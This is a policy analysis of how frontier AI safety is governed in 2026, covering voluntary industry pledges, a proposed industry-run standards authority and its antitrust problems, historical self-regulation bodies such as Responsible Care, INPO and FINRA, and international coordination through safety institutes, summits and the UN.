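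Since Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, its promises to delay a model have depended on what its rivals do. This is difficult to reconcile with the Seoul commitment it signed in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds, which has no exception for competition. OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards after a rival's release raises a similar difficulty, though the conflict is less clear because the clause requires that overall risk not rise.

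Anthropic could reply that the pledge let each company set its own thresholds and that it has not yet released a model that exceeds the ones it set. That may be right, but no summit secretariat, court or evaluator has the authority to decide, so a commitment can lapse without any finding that a company broke it.

### What companies would have done anyway

A perfect compliance score would not show that a pledge had changed what a company does. OpenAI hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and promised the White House that it would do such testing in July. Companies also help write these pledges and have an obvious reason to offer what they already do.

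The best evidence that the 2023 commitments had an effect is a new practice that a company itself linked to the pledge. In October 2023, Google expanded its rewards programme for reporting security flaws to cover generative AI, and presented this as part of carrying out its White House promises. Google might have done so anyway, but the pledge at least gave the employees who wanted the programme an argument and a rough deadline.

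The Seoul commitments allow a cruder but more systematic comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the summit, Google DeepMind by only a few days. The pledge can therefore have prompted at most nine of the twelve frameworks, from the 17 signatories that had none when the summit opened. Nine new frameworks in about a year would still be a considerable achievement for a voluntary promise. But some of these companies also knew that European law would soon require something similar. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and drafts of its Code of Practice appeared from that November. Now that California, New York and Illinois require frameworks too, a new framework is no longer evidence that the Seoul pledge works.

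By mid-September, before anyone signed the Accord, OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to admit outside evaluators, so the Accord's effect will be easier to judge from the other four companies, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. If those four now hire auditors with real access, the Accord will probably have made a difference. For those that the Illinois law covers, it would bring an outside audit forward by about a year, from 2028, though under looser rules on independence.

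Much of the Paris call repeats duties that several of its members already have. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had already signed the EU Code in full, so disclosure and risk assessment were not new to them. The shared repository and the confidential channels for whistleblowers would be new. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, such channels could matter more than another published policy. Their value will depend on whether governments protect employees who use them.

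### The Accord's first deadlines

The Accord contained no dates when the companies signed it. On 3 December 2026, the administration's AI task force met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and they agreed on some dates. The table is based on the White House statement as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

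| Date | Step | Strength of the wording | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Companies "agreed" | The auditor's name, access and right to publish, if the company discloses them |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor alignment and keep models from entering systems unexpectedly | Companies "agreed" | The announcement |
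| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Companies "committed" | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Companies "will aim to" | Whether the company reports a meeting |

The wording is weakest for the board committee, the only one of the four layers with power over management. Companies only aim to have this committee meet by the end of January, so a company that misses the date will not have broken a promise.

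The order of the steps is also awkward, because companies are due to have an auditor a month before they have the minimum standards for the controls it will examine. The early start could be useful if the auditor helps improve the standards, but it would then be checking work it had advised on. The board committee is supposed to meet by the day the standards are due, so its first review may have little to examine beyond whether the right documents exist.

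As of early December, none of the Accord's deadlines had passed, so it was too early to say whether it had been kept. All six companies remained involved, and the text became more specific within ten weeks, which the 2023 commitments never did. By February, outsiders should be able to tell whether each company has named an auditor. But hiring one is an easy test, and OpenAI and Anthropic could probably meet it with evaluators they already have.

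A harder test would come if an auditor reported a fault that could be fixed only by delaying a release. Outsiders would need to know that the auditor had reported the fault, that the board committee had seen the report, and what management did next. The published timetable does not require a company to reveal any of this. Under the Accord, the people best placed to detect a breach all report to the company.

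### Steps towards a rule, or a substitute for one

One explanation of these repeated pledges is that each raises expectations a little and makes the next demand easier. The record supports this fairly well on procedure. In 2023, companies promised to test their models. A year later they promised to publish frameworks by a fixed date, and by 2025 California had made a framework compulsory. The Accord then added external auditors and board committees, and within ten weeks it had deadlines. After each step, legislators could cite a practice that the industry had publicly accepted, which must have made it harder for companies to call it unworkable.

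Pledges of restraint, by contrast, have weakened. The companies that signed the Seoul text promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not contain its risks. None of the Accord's four layers contains such a promise. The Paris call requires companies to have ways of interrupting a model but does not commit them to using them. Most of the developers had signed the Seoul text together, but they split between the two 2026 pledges.

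This fits the rival explanation that governments and companies sign easy pledges instead of binding ones. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content of the Paris call, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". A government can quickly hold a signing ceremony and claim to have acted. Companies get credit for acting responsibly and can tell legislators that a statute is now unnecessary.

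The harm done by substituting a pledge for a harder agreement depends on how likely that agreement was. Suppose a law would deliver a benefit of 1, and a pledge would deliver a fraction *c* of that if no law passes. Without the pledge, the law has a probability *p* of passing, and the pledge lowers this to *r*. The expected benefit is *p* without the pledge and *r* + (1 − *r*)*c* with it, so the pledge is worthwhile if *c* is greater than (*p* − *r*)/(1 − *r*). A pledge that lowers the chance of a law from 30 to 20 percent must therefore deliver more than an eighth of the law's benefit, while one that lowers it from 60 to 20 percent must deliver more than half.

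A weak pledge is therefore easier to defend at the international level, where a binding agreement that includes the United States and China was unlikely in 2026 with or without the Paris call, than in a legislature that is close to passing a law. So far there is little sign that pledges have stopped American states from legislating, since California, New York and Illinois all passed laws after the 2023 and 2024 commitments. Congress passed no frontier safety law in those years, but its many veto players are enough to explain this.

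If pledges are steps toward legislation, bills should begin to require the Accord's auditors and board committees. Companies should instead cite the Accord as a reason to leave those requirements out, or to exempt its signatories, if pledges are substitutes for legislation. The FRONTIER Act could be an early test. Trahan's revised outline came seven weeks after the Accord and still proposed floor preemption, so the signing had evidently not persuaded her that legislation was unnecessary.

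## Industry-run standards bodies and the record of self-regulation

The companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that no federal agency supervises that work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were by then planning a more permanent body, a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It would be a self-regulatory organisation, which is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without government supervision. SAFA would create a small, dense group inside the wider network. Members of such a group can notice defection more easily, but they may also agree on rules that suit only themselves.

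### The Frontier Model Forum and the Appia Foundation

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safeguards and helps fund outside research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum can help members coordinate, for example by settling on common terms for a test, but it cannot make a member run the test or punish one that refuses.

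The Appia Foundation covers a broader subject but has a narrower task. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced on 17 June that Appia will turn international standards and other frameworks into criteria that an assessor can check. Its specifications are modular, and evidence passes down the supply chain. For example, a bank that screens loan applications with another company's model could reuse the developer's evidence about the model and assess only its own part of the system. This saves work, but an error in the developer's evidence could affect every customer that reuses it.

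Appia's named members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Siemens, Mastercard and Ericsson, but not Anthropic. Some members, such as the certification company Nemko, would presumably sell the assessments that Appia makes possible. That gives them a reason to want thorough checks, and perhaps more checks than necessary. Nothing in the announced plan would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

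### How the plan for SAFA developed

In an essay on 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a stronger body, an American-led organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He called for testing that was "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The organisation would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top researchers and a great deal of computing power (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

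The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing such a body before Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September. They first wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays that the draft won too little support inside the administration. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, which is compatible with Stan's account. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

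By 24 September the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. OpenAI had publicly confirmed the joint work on 15 September, but the details come from unnamed people rather than a published charter. Reports of a formal launch were still unconfirmed in early December. According to CNA, the White House statement on its 3 December meeting with the Accord's signatories did not mention SAFA. A working standards authority would have been an obvious source for the minimum standards the companies owed by the end of January.

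### What SAFA would do

SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for auditors and testing laboratories. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, which could be its most valuable job. For the 2023 promise of outside testing, for example, a SAFA rule could require that testers get three weeks of access to the unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, and an auditor could check whether they did.

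The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up. 李 reports that some of them want to add tests to CAISI's, which would increase scrutiny. But if companies began to offer a SAFA test in place of a CAISI test, the work would move from government employees to a body that the tested companies pay for.

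Staffing raises a similar difficulty. The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June 2026, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). 李 lists other people under discussion for leading roles, some of whom had not yet been contacted. They include the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, is a possible scientific adviser. METR already works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Barnes could be advising the body that decides whether METR qualifies as an auditor. Few people understand frontier testing well, and most of those who do have ties of this kind, so SAFA would need firm recusal rules.

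California may set standards for AI auditors before SAFA does. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes two recent state laws. One sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other creates a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. SAFA's approval of an auditor would be worth much less if California would not register that auditor.

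### Who objects, and why

Membership rules were also unsettled in September. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would probably fall outside the first round of assessments. SAFA could include them later if their models crossed a threshold that SAFA would set. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore have a large say in when the rules apply to their rivals.

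A rule can exclude rivals without naming them. Suppose SAFA required every developer to be able to switch off a model after release. A company that runs its model on its own servers could comply, but a company that has published the weights could not, because it cannot recall the copies. There is a real safety argument for the rule, since an open model might prove dangerous, but the rule would also remove a group of cheap competitors. An outsider could not tell from the text which reason the committee had acted on.

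Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. Cohere has a commercial interest in the matter because it competes with these developers, but his complaint may still be right.

Huang and Zuckerberg, by contrast, have questioned new oversight in general. Huang called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a slower industry would probably reduce its sales. If they did help stop the executive order, they also helped remove the government supervision that might have reassured companies like Cohere.

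Critics outside the industry mostly think that companies should not set the rules at all. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a safety leader at OpenAI, said industry self-policing was "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). On 18 November a group of experts advising Governor Newsom, including the academics Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, recommended that the state, not the companies, set baseline standards and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. 李 relays a more weary objection from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by founding another organisation.

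### What rivals may agree on

Antitrust law limits what competing companies can agree to, even when they have good reasons. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to a company that slows development on its own, because there is no agreement. Courts treat agreements among rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits, a test called the rule of reason.

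This gives a rough order of risk for what members of SAFA might do together.

| Joint activity | Likely antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning one another about an attack or a security flaw | Low | It helps each company protect its users and says nothing about prices or plans |
| Publishing a common test that anyone may use | Fairly low | Buyers can compare products, and companies still compete |
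| Agreeing not to release a model until it passes the test | Moderate | It can delay products, but the delay depends on a model's safety |
| Telling one another planned release dates or training schedules | High | Rivals can use the information to avoid competing |
| Agreeing on a maximum pace of development | Highest | It directly limits how fast products improve |

The first row has official support. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several antitrust experts pointed to an earlier statement by the American authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. The second row is reasonably safe only if the committee acts fairly. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit filled a standards meeting with recruits who voted down a rival plastic product. The Supreme Court held that antitrust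 law applied to the steel conduit makers.

Under antitrust law, agreeing to slow down is riskier than agreeing on tests because faster improvement is one of the main things customers get from competition. A safety motive may not be enough to justify such an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held, in effect, that rivals may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. SAFA would therefore find it much easier to defend a rule that no member releases a model that fails a test than a rule that no member starts a larger training run before June.

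### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in Northern California on 18 September 2026, on behalf of a proposed national class of paying customers. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis each publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The complaint also cites the statement that employees of several developers signed in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

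The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint". They accept that any company may slow down by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) notes that they also do not mind companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

The lawsuit is weak on whether there was an agreement. Four executives publicly approved of an idea, but none of the statements in the complaint set a pace or a date, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all. A court may well decide that this is not enough to show an agreement. SAFA could give later plaintiffs a better case because it would hold regular meetings and produce written rules. The lawsuit had no known ruling by early December 2026.

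Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate safety discussions between developers, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some of them. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The company's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought that talking about safety did not require one. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because Lehane was describing safety talks and Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of development.

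The effect of a waiver depends on who grants it. The Justice Department can send companies a letter saying it does not intend to sue over a particular plan. That lowers the risk of a federal case, but state attorneys general and private customers can still sue, and private plaintiffs who win usually receive three times their losses. Only Congress could reliably protect the companies from a lawsuit like the one filed in September.

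Congress gave standards bodies partial protection from antitrust law in 2004. A body that notifies the authorities can limit its liability to actual losses, and courts must judge its standards work under the rule of reason, but the protection does not extend to the companies that take part. The body must also be open and balanced and have an appeals process, so an organisation that three companies run for themselves might not qualify. A law that ordered every developer to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything.

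Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" means that established firms want protection from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

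Attorney General Todd Blanche said his department would prosecute crimes involving AI but would not try to regulate the technology, according to Halk TV's *Dev isimlerin uyarılarını dinlemeyecekler*. He was answering a question about crime and elections, so his remark is weak evidence of his position on antitrust. Neither official announced an antitrust case over the proposed slowdown. Their comments make an early antitrust waiver look unlikely, and companies that cannot get one have a reason to limit SAFA to tests and audits.

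### Responsible Care: rules without penalties

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, less than four years after a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association required every member to accept principles and codes on subjects such as pollution, accident prevention and chemical transport. In the early years, companies mostly judged their own progress. The association had no practice of expelling those that fell short.

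Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used facilities' reports of toxic releases to the US government from 1987 to 1996 and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They estimated each facility's expected releases from its size and line of business, then measured how far its actual releases were above or below that level. They compared the results for companies in the programme with those for chemical companies outside it.

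Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox inferred that some companies had joined for the reputation without doing what membership required. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

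Neither study covers all of the programme's aims, which included preventing another disaster like Bhopal. Non-members may also have improved because Responsible Care raised public expectations of all companies, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Still, the results are a serious warning about industry programmes with open membership and no means of expulsion. The industry later required outside certification.

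SAFA would have one advantage over early Responsible Care, since its plan includes independent auditors. But Stan points out that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined. If an auditor reports a failure and nothing happens, a careless developer can still display its membership, just as a careless chemical company could.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: peers with a regulator behind them

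American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. All operators of commercial nuclear plants in the country belong to it. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades private, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a low ranking embarrasses them.

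Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the industry believed that another accident anywhere could ruin every company. That belief gave members a strong reason to care about one another's standards. They also had less to lose from helping one another, since most electricity companies then served separate areas and did not compete for customers.

Embarrassment alone did not always get plants to improve. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left. The industry's mutual insurer adds pressure by tying its terms to INPO membership and results.

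Frontier developers depend on one another in some of the same ways, since a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring strict laws for all of them. But they also compete for customers, researchers and investors, so a fault in a rival's model may help them as well as threaten them. In December 2026, no federal regulator had the power to close a SAFA member the way the Commission closed Peach Bottom. Insurers could fill part of this gap by refusing to insure developers that failed an audit, though the largest developers might be rich enough to do without insurance.

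INPO's secrecy suited its purpose, because a plant manager is more likely to admit a mistake to a visiting engineer than to a newspaper. Secrecy works when a regulator also has its own inspectors. If SAFA kept its results private without such a regulator, the public would again have to trust the companies.

### FINRA: powers that come from a statute

FINRA, the body Hassabis took as his model, differs from SAFA more than the comparison suggests. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join it. FINRA writes rules, inspects members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its penalties. This supervision also helps protect FINRA from antitrust claims, because Congress chose to let a private body regulate competition among its members under an agency's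 oversight.

Compulsory membership deals with both problems of a voluntary club. A firm cannot escape the rules by staying out, and expulsion is a severe penalty because it usually ends the firm's business with the public. Government supervision also gives outsiders somewhere to complain.

Even this arrangement sometimes fails. FINRA and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage, but they and the Commission missed the fraud he ran alongside it for years. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Commission reviewed the decision, because private bodies may exercise government power only under government control. A statute could give SAFA similar powers, but the private version under discussion in September would have none.

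| | Responsible Care, early years | INPO | FINRA | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must belong | Members of the trade association | In practice, every nuclear operator | Nearly all brokers that serve the public | Nobody |
| Who checks | Mostly the company itself | Staff of INPO and other operators | FINRA's examiners | Approved auditors, and possibly SAFA |
| Cost of failing | Very little | Embarrassment, insurance terms, pressure on the board | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Undecided |
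| Government role | None in running the programme | A regulator that can close plants | An agency that approves rules and reviews penalties | None |

### A small group or everyone

Critics usually underrate the case for starting with three companies. In the earlier game among six developers, each one that shows restraint gives up 2 and adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including its own. If only two hold back, they gain nothing, but three gain 1 each, so three is the smallest group that benefits from acting together. A member can still get 2 by cheating while the other two hold back. If they would notice and stop, though, its payoff soon falls to 0, and cheating is easier to notice among three companies than among six.

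By the same arithmetic, the group may not grow. The three developers outside it get 3 each without giving up anything. If one of them joined as the fourth member, it would get only 2, because it would then bear the burden of restraint. A small group can therefore work yet attract few new members, unless membership also brings benefits such as cheaper insurance, government contracts or lighter legal duties.

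This result depends on each careful developer reducing the danger a little. That fits accidents like the break-ins of 2026, since fewer careless tests mean fewer break-ins, but not a danger that a single developer can create for everyone. In the assurance game, where restraint helps only if all six hold back, three companies that held back alone would each lose 2. Even an excellent SAFA would then not protect against a model from Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer.

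Three companies can reasonably begin with incident reports, shared tests and standards for auditors, because others can adopt these later and little is lost if they do not. They are poorly placed to limit the pace of development, because such a limit must cover many companies and carries the greatest antitrust risk. For the same reasons, they should not be the only ones to decide which models count as frontier models. An independent panel or a government agency could set that threshold and hear appeals from excluded companies.

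Amodei already seems to want more than an industry-run body. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* reports that on 30 November he called for a law with government-approved tests and outside audits that could block an unsafe model. SAFA's tests could be a first draft of those requirements. But if SAFA's tests were weak, the companies would have a finished standard to offer lawmakers in place of a stricter one.

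## International coordination through many bodies or one

An American standards authority would have little power over a developer in China, and an American law applies to foreign companies only if they do business in the United States. Governments therefore need some agreement with each other to cover every frontier developer. They already discuss AI in the G7, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the United Nations, a series of summits and a network of testing institutes, none of which has authority over the others.

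### Regime complexes

A regime complex is a set of overlapping international institutions that govern one subject without a hierarchy among them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources, the seeds and genes that breeders use to develop crops. Separate agreements on patents, farming and biodiversity all had rules about who could own or use these resources. A government that disliked the patent rules could raise the matter in the biodiversity talks, and negotiators in each forum had to work around decisions from the others.

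In 2011, Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that governments' interests on climate change differed too much for one comprehensive treaty. They argued that a regime complex, a looser set of agreements, could adapt to new knowledge and let willing countries go ahead. But they also warned that it could be full of gaps and contradictions.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that a treaty on one problem can both help and hinder efforts on another. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and because many of them also trap heat, it slowed global warming before any climate treaty existed. But it also encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that governments did not agree to phase down until 2016. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses this as an example of what can happen when no institution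 is responsible for resolving conflicts between treaties.

### Six considerations from the history of treaties

Cihon, Maas and Kemp compared centralised and fragmented arrangements in trade, the environment and arms control. They use "centralisation" to mean the extent to which a single global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates AI.

Their argument from political power favours a single body. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) rules are so powerful that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. An AI agency with similar standing could require tests that a summit can only recommend. But the WTO had American support from the start and may owe its power to that support. President Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation in November 2026, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

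Centralisation is also more efficient and makes participation easier. One secretariat needs only one team of scarce machine learning experts, and a small country or charity can follow one set of meetings more easily than ten. Environmental policy has hundreds of agreements, and the meetings, reporting and funding they require are a burden even for rich countries.

The main argument on the other side is that international agreements take a long time. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the round of trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. If governments began negotiating an AI treaty at the next summit, in June 2027, and it took as long as Kyoto, it would enter into force in 2038.

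Cihon and colleagues add that a central body may fail to adapt when the technology changes, and that its failure could discredit later proposals. Companies would also have only one institution to lobby, although if there were many, the largest companies could afford to send people to every forum and smaller groups could not.

Any agreement must also trade the number of countries that join against the strictness of what they promise. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later left anyway. Suppose a strict AI treaty removed 60 percent of the danger from each developer it covered but attracted only countries with a third of the frontier developers. Suppose a weak treaty covered every developer and removed 15 percent. The strict treaty would remove 20 percent of the total danger, slightly more than the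 weak treaty, but this advantage would disappear if customers and researchers moved to developers the strict treaty didn't cover.

Forum shopping, the international form of venue shopping, can help rich countries or campaigners. Rich countries moved intellectual property from a UN trade forum to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines left a slow UN process and won a ban outside it.

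Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. After the United States blocked it in the G7, the talks moved to the OECD. The resulting Global Partnership on AI began with 15 members in 2020 and joined with the OECD in 2024, when 44 governments took part. Changing forums got around the American objection, but the partnership only studies and advises.

The last consideration, policy coordination, is also mixed. A central body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate without one. The World Trade Organization grew out of an earlier tariff agreement and many smaller deals, though this took decades.

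Cihon, Maas and Kemp leave open whether one central institution would be better than many separate bodies. They warn that a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation, and recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps. They wrote before ChatGPT, and AI has since progressed faster, which makes their concern about the slowness of a central institution more important. The trade-off between wide membership and strict rules probably matters most for frontier AI, because nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China, and a strict treaty that lacked either country would leave much of the risk uncovered.

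### Building on what exists

A loose structure can gain new functions without a new agency. Kerry and colleagues describe how the White House commitments of 2023 became the basis for a G7 code of conduct later that year, under a Japanese initiative called the Hiroshima Process. Another 49 governments joined a group supporting the code, and in 2024 the OECD developed a system for companies to report how they were carrying it out. Small groups of similar countries can agree quickly, and others can join once a text exists.

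The whole sequence took less time than the negotiation of the Kyoto Protocol alone, and this speed is a strength of the network model. But the original promises lacked deadlines and thresholds for compliance, and dozens more governments supported them without adding either. The sequence also spread from the G7 without reaching China.

Kerry and colleagues published their argument through the Brookings Institution, which receives donations from Meta and Microsoft. Brookings states that donations do not influence its findings, but both companies would probably prefer a collection of advisory bodies to an inspectorate.

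The main alternative is a single agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and OpenAI's Sam Altman both called for a similar body for AI in 2023. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and count fuel rods, while an AI inspector would have to examine software that its owner can copy or alter in minutes. The agency would also need access to American and Chinese developers, and either government could refuse it.

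### The network of safety institutes

The closest thing to an international inspectorate is a network of government institutes that test AI models. Britain and the United States announced the first institutes around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. The network launched in San Francisco a year later with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Some members take part through bodies that are not called institutes, such as the EU's AI Office.

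Members soon began testing models together.

| Joint test | What members tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | General knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages | Small differences in method can change a model's score |
| Early 2025 | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check automated grading |
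| Mid-2025 | Whether AI agents leak data, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks | Testers need to read what an agent did along the way, as well as its final result |

Agreeing on how to measure something is mostly a coordination problem, like agreeing on a format for test results, and the network made progress on it without any power to punish members. The first lesson is especially useful for joint commitments, because without it two governments could test the same model, get different scores and accuse each other of bias.

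The tests required nothing of developers, however. Members used models with downloadable weights in the first two exercises, so they did not need a company's permission. Access to unreleased models from OpenAI or Anthropic has depended mainly on those companies' voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes, and a shared method for testing such models helps only the institutes that have access to them.

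The network's purpose has also narrowed. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, a few months before the American one became CAISI. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the technical work fairly well and probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay involved, but a group that measures models has less reason to say when a model is too dangerous to release.

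The network has no treaty or permanent secretariat, which keeps it cheap and flexible but makes it depend heavily on whichever government is organising the work. The United States chaired it at first, and Britain took over as coordinator when the name changed. A few permanent staff could keep the test records, arrange further exercises and maintain contacts when governments change. That would make the network somewhat less fragile without creating an agency that needs ratification in every country.

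China signed the Bletchley declaration but not the later one in Seoul, and it was not a founding member of the network. Chinese universities and research institutes have their own safety network, and the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. China could therefore promote a separate centre instead of joining a group that its rivals started. Shared tests on downloadable models would be a modest way to connect the two, because many leading Chinese models are downloadable and neither side would have to reveal a secret model.

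### The summits

The summit series that produced the institutes has followed a similar course. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion article, notes that the first meeting was a "Safety" summit, while later ones in Paris and New Delhi had the themes "Action" and "Impact". The New Delhi meeting in February 2026 ended with a non-binding declaration on cooperation. India also persuaded frontier companies to study AI's effects on a voluntary basis.

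A broader agenda gave more countries a reason to attend, since many care more about getting access to AI than about the risks of the most advanced models. However, the summits may have covered each topic in less depth as a result. They still provide deadlines for companies and governments. The Seoul pledge, for example, made safety frameworks due before the Paris summit.

### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership and has moved faster than its reputation suggests. Its 40-member scientific panel and annual Global Dialogue grew out of a 2024 agreement among member states. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that days before a Geneva summit in July 2026, the panel warned that policymakers might not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act. The Dialogue held its first meeting on 6 and 7 July.

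A separate UN commission launched that week has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. It aims to widen access to AI and does not regulate. Critics objected that it has no members from civil society or universities. A central body can make participation cheaper, as Cihon, Maas and Kemp argue, but groups that it does not admit miss that benefit.

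Komaitis (2026), in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva*, argued beforehand that the Dialogue would be largely irrelevant if it avoided security. UN members had limited it to non-military uses, which makes security hard to address. He also compared the Dialogue to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's first meeting, in Geneva in 1985, which settled little but showed that rivals could talk before they trusted each other. That comparison fits talks between the United States and China better than a forum open to 193 countries.

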